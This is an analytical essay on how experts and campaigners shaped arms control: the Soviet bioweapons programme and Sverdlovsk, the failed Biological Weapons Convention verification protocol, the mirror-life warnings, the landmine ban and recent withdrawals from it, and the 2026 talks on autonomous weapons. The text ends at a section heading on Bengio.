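Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having. A friend of his who had negotiated for the Soviet Union explained that officials from several ministries usually have to discuss a secret weapons programme before it starts, and somebody from the foreign ministry can then ask what will happen if other countries find out. That may well have stopped some governments, though it did not stop the Soviet one.

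### The Soviet programme

In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped to persuade the leadership that modern biology could produce much better weapons. Brezhnev approved a large new programme, much of it hidden inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Like Meselson, Ovchinnikov had scientific standing and access to those in power, but he used them for the opposite purpose at nearly the same time. Haas's theory can explain how experts gain such influence, but it doesn't imply that they will use it for arms control.

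Some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too. Congressional hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order, and Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. The revelations may have helped to sustain it, but Soviet leaders had approved the expansion before the hearings.

The convention did not expose any of this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the outside world learned about the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, escaped to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed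 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the main Russian military laboratories.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The first strong public sign of the programme had come much earlier, in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and the United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference.

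The CIA asked Meselson for his opinion. He thought the meat explanation was possible, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and asked the Soviet government for permission to investigate. He met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986, and two years later helped bring several of them to the United States, where they presented their evidence of tainted meat. He found their account plausible, but critics thought he had lent his reputation to a lie.

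He was finally able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992 with a small team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Guillemin interviewed the families to find out where each victim had been in the days before falling ill.

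When the team mapped those places, most fell in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther out, farm animals had died in villages along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April and not on the other possible days. Contaminated meat would not have caused deaths in a pattern that matched the wind. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *Science* in 1994 that an accidental release from the laboratory had killed at least 66 people.

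Meselson passed Haas's test for an epistemic community because he published the evidence that his earlier view was wrong. But getting that evidence took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet Union. For most of that time he had relied on data from the Soviet government, which was itself under suspicion, and, though he meant well, had made a false explanation look more respectable.

In another dispute, Meselson's position was better supported. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", on villagers in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots on leaves were bee droppings. Most specialists now agree, although the American government never withdrew the charge. The convention had no inspectors, so in both episodes much of the investigating fell to volunteers, who could reach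 a suspected site only if the local government let them in.

In 1990 Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist and lawyer at the University of Sussex, founded the Harvard Sussex Program to do this kind of work permanently. It published a bulletin that many diplomats used as a reference, brought officials and scientists together in private, and drafted a treaty that would let courts try individuals for making or using chemical or biological weapons. No government has managed to get it adopted.

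### The inspection protocol

Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the Soviet revelations made governments more interested in verification. A group of government experts reported in 1993 that no single measure would be reliable, but that a combination could be useful. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in Geneva in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete text of about 200 pages. Under this draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would make short visits to some of them, chosen at random, and could send a team to investigate a suspected violation.

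In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the text and said no redrafting would fix it. Wampler records three worries, about verification, American defensive research and business secrets. The text's supporters, including most of America's European allies, had an answer to each.

| Issue | American objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Catching cheats | A government could hide weapons work in a site it had not declared | Inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive, even if they missed some of it |
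| Defensive research | Visitors might learn where American defences were weak | Other countries suspect secret defensive work of being something worse |
| Business secrets | Drug companies could lose valuable information | The host could limit what visitors saw, and chemical companies already accepted stricter inspections |

The supporters' point about suspicion looked stronger that September, when the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects. The government called them defensive, but some lawyers thought they came close to breaking the convention. The projects may also have been a reason for the refusal.

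Industry was more cooperative in the chemical weapons negotiations than in the biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont lent employees to help design the convention's inspections, partly to improve the industry's reputation after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* attacked pesticides, and partly to protect their own interests. In the biological weapons negotiations, the American drug companies' association opposed routine visits to its members' factories.

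Meselson blames the association for this and says it never asked the companies. His evidence is a lunch with Roy Vagelos, who ran Merck until he retired in 1994 and who said he would have welcomed inspectors. Vagelos argued that drug factories contain few important secrets because the price of a drug depends mostly on research, trials and marketing, and little on the cost of making it. The argument is good, but it comes from one man, and by Meselson's account they spoke after the Americans had pulled out, when Vagelos no longer ran Merck.

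The protocol faced other obstacles besides American companies. Several developing countries wanted it to weaken Western export controls on biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that others thought would create loopholes. Specialists also disagreed about whether the text was worth having. Meselson himself warns that a weak inspection system could do harm by showing governments how easily they could get away with cheating. Haas would not expect experts this divided to have much influence over a reluctant government.

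### The talks in 2026

Governments have discussed the convention every year since then without reopening negotiations on that text. In 2022 they set up the present working group. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. This was a striking change of tone, since the United States had ended the earlier talks. The system would still need other governments to provide data or admit inspectors.

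The working group's most promising proposal is a modest one, a body that would follow new science and report to the members every year. NTI reports that delegates made progress on it at the August 2026 session. The body would have a harder job than the ozone treaty's panels, because it could describe what new techniques make possible but could not measure how many secret programmes exist.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed what the convention still lacked, including a permanent scientific body and any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He warned that AI and biotechnology were making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain. In late November, Khotcholava (2026) had argued in *Strengthening the Biological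 Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* for measures that also cover threats to farming and equipment. A wider scope is sensible in principle, but it would give the delegates more to agree on with very little time left.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A *mirror organism* would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about the risk thought making one would take at least a decade.

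On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They feared that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural enemies. If such bacteria escaped, the damage could be enormous and irreversible.

The group included specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity, as well as two Nobel prize winners, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Some members had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one but stopped after discussing the risks with colleagues. Her decision made the warning more credible because she was arguing against her own research.

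They asked scientists not to create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed that these would be safe, and asked funders not to fund attempts. They did not want to stop work on mirror-image medicines. The Biological Weapons Convention would not have been enough, because it already forbids making a mirror organism as a weapon but allows peaceful research. A well-meaning researcher could still cause the accident they feared.

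Some of the authors then helped to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that arranges further discussion. Scientists, funders and officials met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. The British government's science office published a technical note on the subject. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither document is binding, but it had taken Meselson six years to get a formal review from one government.

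The scientists had several advantages that he lacked. No army owned mirror organisms, no company sold them, and only a few laboratories had thought of making them, so governments could support a ban while giving up almost nothing. Haas would expect the experts to do well because the danger is new and technical and most of them agree about it, while sceptics would expect the same result because nobody powerful stands to lose. Even a complete ban would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

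By warning publicly, the mirror life scientists also risked giving somebody the idea, which Meselson says he tried to avoid. He prefers to keep quiet about biological weapons and says he wrote mostly for private circulation, although the 1967 petition, which made the front page of the *New York Times*, was an exception. The group needed publicity because it had to reach every laboratory that might try to create mirror life, not just one president.

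Researchers have agreed more easily about the final step, making a complete organism, than about the steps before it. At Manchester, they argued over how early in the work a ban should begin. A ban on only the final step would allow useful chemistry, but a determined group could get very close to making a complete organism. Starting the ban at an earlier step would be safer but would stop research that some of those present were doing.

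## Landmines: can a ban last without the great powers?

Scientists tried to stop mirror life before anyone had made it, but the landmine campaigners wanted governments to give up a weapon that most armies already stocked. An *antipersonnel mine* is a small explosive that goes off when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire. Armies lay mines to slow an attacker or protect a position. Because the victim sets it off, a mine can injure a farmer as easily as a soldier, and it may do so decades after the war has ended.

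### Six organisations in New York

In October 1992 six organisations agreed in New York to campaign together for a complete ban. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) lists them as Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and three American groups: Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several of them cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign, which had more than 1,400 member organisations in about 90 countries by late 1999.

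The campaigners had an early ally in Patrick Leahy, a US senator who had just won a one-year halt to American mine exports. In January 1993 he wrote to Handicap International to encourage a French request for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with a weak protocol on landmines. France made the request a few weeks later, so within four months of the New York meeting a state had begun to move landmines onto the formal agenda.

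### What the experts contributed

Armies generally argued that mines did harm when soldiers misused them, so governments should regulate their use. Surgeons and deminers had evidence that much of the harm came from the weapon itself.

In a 1991 *British Medical Journal* paper, two Red Cross surgeons, Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver, described 757 patients with mine injuries. People who stepped on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg, and the blast drove soil and bits of shoe deep into the remaining tissue. Those who picked up a mine lost hands or eyes. A later Red Cross study of blood use in war surgery, which Rutherford cites, found that mine victims needed far more blood than most other patients. American human rights groups estimated that one in every 236 people in Cambodia had lost a limb.

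Deminers found the mines hard to remove because soldiers had seldom kept maps, floods had moved some of the mines, and many were mostly plastic, so metal detectors could miss them. The United Nations estimated that a mine bought for as little as $3 cost $300 to $1,000 to clear.

In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross challenged the military case for mines with a study by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and former UN demining expert. Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had clearly decided the outcome. A minefield could delay an attacker if troops watched it and could fire on anyone trying to clear it, but armies often failed to do this. Mines also injured the soldiers who laid them. Dozens of officers from many countries endorsed his conclusions. That April, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf,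 who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, published an open letter supporting a ban.

The experts had weaker evidence for how many mines there were in the world, because nobody had a reliable way to count them. In 1994 the State Department estimated that 80 to 110 million were in the ground, and Blagden had suggested that there might be more than 200 million. After governments signed the treaty, critics argued publicly that these figures were far too high, and the State Department lowered its estimate. The case for a ban did not depend on the total, since ten mines can keep a village out of its fields as effectively as a thousand. But campaigners had repeated the large numbers for years with more confidence than the evidence justified.

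### Why the campaigners changed forum

The review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and failed to agree on anything about mines. It resumed in Geneva and finished in May 1996 with an amended protocol, after Pakistan dropped its objections at the last moment. About forty governments now supported a complete ban, but under the consensus rule they could not outvote the others.

The amended protocol relied largely on mines that would disable themselves. At least 90 per cent of scattered mines had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. Armies could still lay ordinary mines by hand in fenced and guarded areas, and could put off some of the requirements for nine years. The protocol also defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Campaigners objected to "primarily"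 because a government could claim that a mine had some other main purpose.

During the Geneva talks, campaigners convened separate meetings of the governments that wanted a ban, and Canada offered to host the next one. Fifty states came to Ottawa in October 1996 as full participants and 24 as observers, according to Global Rift. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had not warned most of them that he would close the conference by inviting them back to sign a treaty, and several diplomats were furious.

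Austria drafted a text, which governments discussed at a series of meetings before negotiating the final version in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a complete ban could participate fully. If the participants could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them could adopt the treaty. The campaign was allowed in the room, which would have been very unusual at a disarmament conference.

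The United States joined late, with five demands that it presented as a package. It wanted:

- an exception for Korea
- a delay before the treaty took effect
- a changed definition of an antipersonnel mine
- stricter verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency

The definition mattered because some American weapons scattered antitank mines along with antipersonnel mines to protect them. American officials wanted to classify these antipersonnel mines as part of the antitank system. The American branch of the campaign issued a press release headed "When Is an Antipersonnel Landmine Not a Mine?—When It Is American".

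The other delegations gave the Americans an extra day to find a compromise but would not accept their package of proposals. The United States withdrew the proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty without a vote. The voting rule still mattered because under it the United States could not block the treaty, only threaten to stay out.

| | Amended protocol, 1996 | Ottawa Treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
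| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds majority if there was no consensus |
| Antipersonnel mines | Allowed, with conditions | Banned in all circumstances |
| Existing stocks | Governments could keep mines that met the rules | Members must destroy them within four years, apart from a few kept for training |
| Mined land | Governments must clear it or fence it off after fighting ends | Members must clear it within ten years, unless the others grant an extension |
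| United States, Russia and China | All eventually joined | None has joined |

The change of forum looks decisive, because much the same governments had discussed much the same evidence in Geneva 16 months earlier and had produced only restrictions. Other things had changed too. Britain and France elected new governments in the spring of 1997, and both then moved towards a ban. But under the old rule, India or Russia could have blocked the treaty even with Britain and France in favour. (The conventional weapons convention still works by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes that November's failure to American and Russian opposition.)

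The ban treaty placed no obligations on the states with the largest stocks, but the weaker protocol did, so the two agreements complement each other more than the campaigners tended to admit. A complete ban is easier to monitor, though, since nobody has to judge whether a mine is a permitted type.

### Price and Rutherford

The political scientist Richard Price's influential account of the campaign, *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), argues that campaigners changed what governments thought was acceptable in war, partly by linking landmines to an existing taboo. Governments had just signed a treaty banning chemical weapons, which many people already considered too cruel and indiscriminate to use. Campaigners described mines in similar terms, so a minister could see a landmine ban as an extension of a rule the government already accepted.

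Price also thinks campaigners reversed the burden of proof. At first they had to show that mines did enough harm to justify a ban, but by 1997 armies had to show that their need for mines outweighed the injuries. In Oslo, for example, the American government, which had once treated mines as ordinary equipment, was arguing for exceptions for one border and a particular family of weapons.

The comparison with chemical weapons does not explain the timing of the landmine ban. Gas already had a terrible reputation when governments negotiated the original landmine protocol in 1980, yet they agreed only on weak rules. Some other change was needed, such as the end of the Cold War or the return of refugees to mined land in Cambodia.

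Kenneth Rutherford's account focuses more on how landmines reached the agenda. He was an American aid worker in Somalia when a mine blew up his vehicle in 1993, and he lost both legs. He testified to Leahy's Senate subcommittee the following May, at a hearing the Defense Department declined to attend. He later became a political scientist.

Rutherford draws on research that found that news coverage influences both which subjects people consider important and which features of a subject they notice. Campaigners first made landmines a prominent issue. They then drew attention to the injuries mines caused and how little military value they had, rather than to their role as a defensive barrier, as described in military manuals. A photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997 did both.

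Once governments were discussing a ban, Rutherford argues, campaigners used other methods to change those governments' positions. They publicised the injuries mines caused, encouraged politicians to compete for leadership, and pointed out contradictions in the arguments of governments that opposed a ban. President Clinton, for instance, had called at the United Nations in 1994 for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, which made his later refusal to sign the treaty harder to defend. South Africa's support was especially useful because it had made mines and used them widely in neighbouring countries. It announced its own ban in early 1997 and supplied the chairman of the Oslo conference.

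The evidence for Rutherford's claim about the agenda is strong. No major government was proposing a complete ban in 1992, and Leahy's letter helps document the first steps towards the review. It is harder to show that campaigners changed governments' beliefs rather than persuaded them to give up something they no longer valued. Rutherford was also a prominent campaigner, so he had an interest in the campaign's success.

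### Had mines become dispensable?

A sceptic can argue from the campaigners' own expert evidence that governments gave up very little by signing, if Blagden was right that mines rarely affected the outcome of a war. The Cold War had ended, and NATO's armies in Germany no longer expected to have to slow a Soviet advance. Mines were so cheap that few companies earned much from them. The treaty also didn't cover antivehicle mines, which most armies valued more, and it allowed devices that a soldier sets off by hand.

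The states that stayed out of the ban often had the borders where mines seemed most useful. Rutherford records that India and Pakistan cited security, Russia mentioned its borders and nuclear plants, and the United States cited Korea. Finland, which had planned to use mines against a Russian invasion, did not join until 2012.

This explanation is less convincing for America's allies. Fourteen of NATO's sixteen members signed the treaty in 1997, although the United States had asked them to weaken it. Some had made and exported mines until a few years earlier. If they had privately considered mines useless, they could have stopped buying them without taking on a permanent legal duty or offending their most important ally. Campaigners had probably made it embarrassing to keep even a modestly useful weapon.

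If the sceptics are right, treaty members are likely to return to mines when they face a serious threat of invasion. Those who stress framing expect the stigma against mines to restrain even governments outside the treaty.

### The record since 1999

The treaty took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. The campaign set up its own research network to check compliance, and its annual report, Landmine Monitor (2025), fills much of the role that official inspectors would have under another treaty. Compliance is easier to check for landmines than for biological weapons, because mines leave victims and fragments that local researchers can examine.

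Members have destroyed 55 million mines, which is the treaty's clearest achievement. Most of the world's remaining stock belongs to states outside the treaty. The campaign has estimated Russia's share at 26.5 million, with much smaller numbers in China, India, Pakistan and the United States. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2025 Landmine Monitor listed only 12 that still produced them or had not ruled out doing so. Of these, it judged that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively producing or developing them.

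Clearance has gone more slowly. According to Global Rift, 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 had it in 2024, and Croatia announced in March 2026 that it had finished. But Landmine Monitor counts only five members that completed clearance between 2014 and 2025, and most of those still clearing land had been doing so for twenty years or more. Surveyors found that about 80 per cent of the land members declared safe in 2024 was not mined, so it needed no digging. The early maps, like the early global totals, had evidently exaggerated the problem in places.

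Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999, by the campaign's count, and roughly nine a day in 2013. In 2025 they killed or injured 6,929 people, or 19 a day. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase over the previous year.

These totals are a poor measure of whether members have kept their promises. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half the casualties in 2025, according to ABC News. Many of Syria's victims were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups also make their own mines, which caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties recorded in 2024, more than any other type of device. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, which is more worrying for the treaty.

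Few governments have used the weapon openly. Landmine Monitor's 2025 report lists Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea as users. Thailand accused Cambodia, a member of the treaty, of laying new mines along their border that year, and Cambodia denied it. The denial is mild evidence for Price's argument, since a government that didn't fear the stigma could have defended its use of mines. The United States had largely avoided using antipersonnel mines since 1991, but in late 2024 it announced two transfers of them to Ukraine, apparently reversing an export ban dating from Leahy's first success.

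### The withdrawals

No country had left the treaty until 2025. Five countries, all bordering Russia, have since withdrawn. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government gives formal notice.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
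|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

MAG dates all five withdrawals to 2026, but the Baltic ones took effect in late December 2025. Report.az's *Latvia withdraws from convention banning anti-personnel mines* gives 27 December for Latvia, and Brussels Signal (2025) gives the same date for Lithuania.

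The five governments did not reject the ideas behind the ban. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, says the country "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the treaty. In the notice that the United Nations (2025) circulated to members, Poland promises to limit harm to civilians and keep supporting mine clearance. The stigma against landmines was apparently still strong enough that these governments felt they had to explain their decision, but it did not stop them from leaving.

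They also planned to make mines. Brussels Signal reports that Lithuania intended to start in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that by November, Poland and Finland were planning to produce millions. None of the five is among the governments that the campaign's 2026 report found to have used mines.

The military argument has changed since 1996. In 2023 Russian minefields helped to stop a major Ukrainian offensive. Russia monitored these fields with troops and drones and could fire on anyone clearing them. According to the Red Cross study, mines could work under those conditions. Antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows, did a large part of the damage, so the battle is weaker evidence for antipersonnel mines than it may seem. The Ukrainian news agency UNN quotes the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska as saying that Ukraine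 laid almost three million antipersonnel mines at the start of the invasion and greatly delayed the Russians. Her figure is far higher than anything the campaign's researchers have confirmed.

Ukraine could not leave so easily, because a country still at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced a suspension, arguing that a state may set aside some of its obligations while it is fighting. UN News (2025) reports that the campaign's researchers reject this interpretation. They have the better legal argument, because members promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, and a ban that governments could suspend in wartime would protect very few people. The 2025 report found growing signs that Ukraine was using mines, some apparently dropped by drones, and the 2026 report concluded that it was.

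The United States had raised this problem in Oslo when it asked for a right to withdraw in an emergency. The other governments refused because they wanted the ban to hold in wartime. Their rule has kept Ukraine legally bound but hasn't stopped it from using mines. A looser rule would have let Ukraine, and probably other members, leave lawfully.

The withdrawals fit the sceptics' prediction well. The five countries joined when relations with Russia were calmer and left after it invaded Ukraine. Russia's absence from the treaty mattered a good deal, since these governments were reluctant to give up a weapon that Russia was using on a huge scale.

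Sceptics have a harder time explaining Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO but has stayed in the treaty. Its border is short, remote and Arctic, so mines would be less useful there than in Finland or Lithuania. Norway also hosted the Oslo conference and has paid for mine clearance for decades, and its politicians may feel a responsibility for the ban that politicians in countries that joined later do not.

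The ban has lasted for most of the states that accepted it. The five departures came to about 3 per cent of the membership, and most members have shown no sign of leaving. But the ban has failed to restrain mine use in the European war where it was most needed. It will face a harder test if the five countries start laying mines in peacetime, because their NATO allies will then have to decide how far they can help without breaking the ban themselves.

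### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then behave much like landmines. In 2006 governments could not agree to negotiate a ban under the conventional weapons convention, so Norway invited willing states to negotiate one outside it. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Many of the landmine campaigners took part, and MAG (2026) describes the landmine treaty as the inspiration for the new convention.

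The cluster munitions treaty has more than 110 members, which have destroyed nearly all the stocks they declared, but the United States, Russia and China have again stayed out. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, three months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than the year before, according to MAG (2026). Fruet notes that the members met in autumn 2026 in Laos, the most heavily bombed country.

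Campaigners tried a similar approach to nuclear weapons, starting with conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and how little doctors could help. This time the negotiations took place at the United Nations, but under General Assembly rules that allowed a vote. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

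The nuclear ban took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of which has nuclear weapons. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that the nuclear-armed states increased spending on their arsenals in 2026. Nearly all of NATO signed the landmine treaty against American wishes, but no NATO member has joined the nuclear one. America's allies depend on American nuclear weapons for their security in a way they never depended on mines.

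## How AI risk reached the United Nations

Some of the people who had worked for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions next campaigned against *autonomous weapons*, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Few armies had such weapons at the time. The campaign brought military AI to disarmament talks in Geneva in 2014. The wider fear that people could lose control of advanced AI reached the General Assembly about ten years later, through computer scientists, summit meetings and the UN Secretary-General.

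### From four academics to a campaign

The campaign against autonomous weapons began with a physicist, Jürgen Altmann; a roboticist, Noel Sharkey; and two philosophers, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They had read one another's papers and found that they shared worries about American plans for armed robots. In September 2009 they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control at a meeting in Sheffield, which one of them joined online. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that governments had not yet discussed the subject with one another.

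The committee wanted talks on five subjects, including limits on ordinary remote-controlled drones and a ban on robot weapons in space. A workshop in Berlin in 2010 produced a longer statement, which 21 people signed. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the landmine and cluster munition bans, began raising the issue with other organisations, and in February 2012 Human Rights Watch got in touch. That October the committee met Human Rights Watch and several other groups, including Pugwash, in New York, and they agreed to campaign for a treaty. Human Rights Watch published a report on "killer robots" in November, and three days later the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons.

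The coalition launched its campaign in London in April 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November to hold a meeting of experts. France, the sponsor state, chaired the convention's meeting that year.

This timing fits Carpenter's argument about gatekeepers. The four founders spent 29 months without getting the subject onto a formal agenda, and governments agreed to talks 21 months after Human Rights Watch took an interest. But officials were already thinking about these weapons. The Pentagon can't have written its directive in three days, and Philip Alston, a UN human rights investigator, had warned the General Assembly about robot weapons in 2010. Human Rights Watch may have joined partly because it saw the subject becoming more important.

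The founders' aims also became narrower. The coalition sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons and left aside the remote-controlled drones that several armies were already using. *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) announced that the committee had achieved the first part of its mission, but listed only two of the committee's original five subjects. Narrowing the aim was probably sensible, because governments give up less by banning weapons they have not bought.

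Sharkey was writing after the first meeting in Geneva, in May 2014, which 87 countries attended. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Nobody argued strongly for the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic suggested that they could be desirable. The experts disagreed about whether machines could follow the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Sharkey doubted it, while the American roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines might eventually do so better than frightened soldiers. Campaigners, who had no survivors to bring to Geneva as the landmine campaigners had, relied more on the argument that a person should always make the decision to kill, whatever machines could do.

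### Talks that any government could block

The convention's parties held three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and some of the governments most likely to build the weapons did not want a treaty. Russia, the United States, India and others blocked negotiations on one at the 2021 review conference. From 2024 the expert group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for anything from a treaty to a political declaration.

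Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led a series of resolutions there, and 152 states voted for the first one in December 2023. In November 2025, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a text asking the convention's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation". The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

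The resolution therefore sent the question back to a body where either of them could block it. Many supporters wanted any agreement to include the leading military powers and were not ready to give up on the convention. In August 2026, the United Nations and the Red Cross still called the review conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

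Support for negotiations had grown quickly by then. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted just over 40 states in favour at the start of an expert meeting in March 2026 and more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties in favour, barely more than half. That would have been too few to open negotiations even under a two-thirds rule like the one governments used for the landmine treaty.

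The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate called the group's draft a solid basis for further work. The review conference still had to decide what that work would be.

### The 2026 review conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, and Guterres had been calling since 2023 for a treaty by 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate changed during the rest of the week.

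| Time | What the text would have asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either negotiate or merely "consider and formulate" either a protocol or one or more "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
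| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold works with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of this account is hearsay, such as a rumour that Russia's delegate had no instructions to accept any negotiations. But nobody disputes the outcome, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

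The consensus rule gave supporters of a treaty much more reason to compromise than Russia. Without an agreement, the supporters would have lost their talks, while Russia would have lost very little, so the supporters made nearly all the concessions. They will face the same difficulty again, because the parties must write the instrument by consensus and would need consensus again to make it a binding protocol.

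The word "elaborate" probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. A Russian-sponsored General Assembly resolution in 2019 set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that treaty in 2024. The more serious loss is that the new mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and what, if anything, it will forbid.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would focus on its shortcomings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president argued at the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

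Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to negotiate them elsewhere, as they did with landmines. They could probably win a vote in the General Assembly, but the resulting treaty would almost certainly leave out the United States and Russia.

### Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

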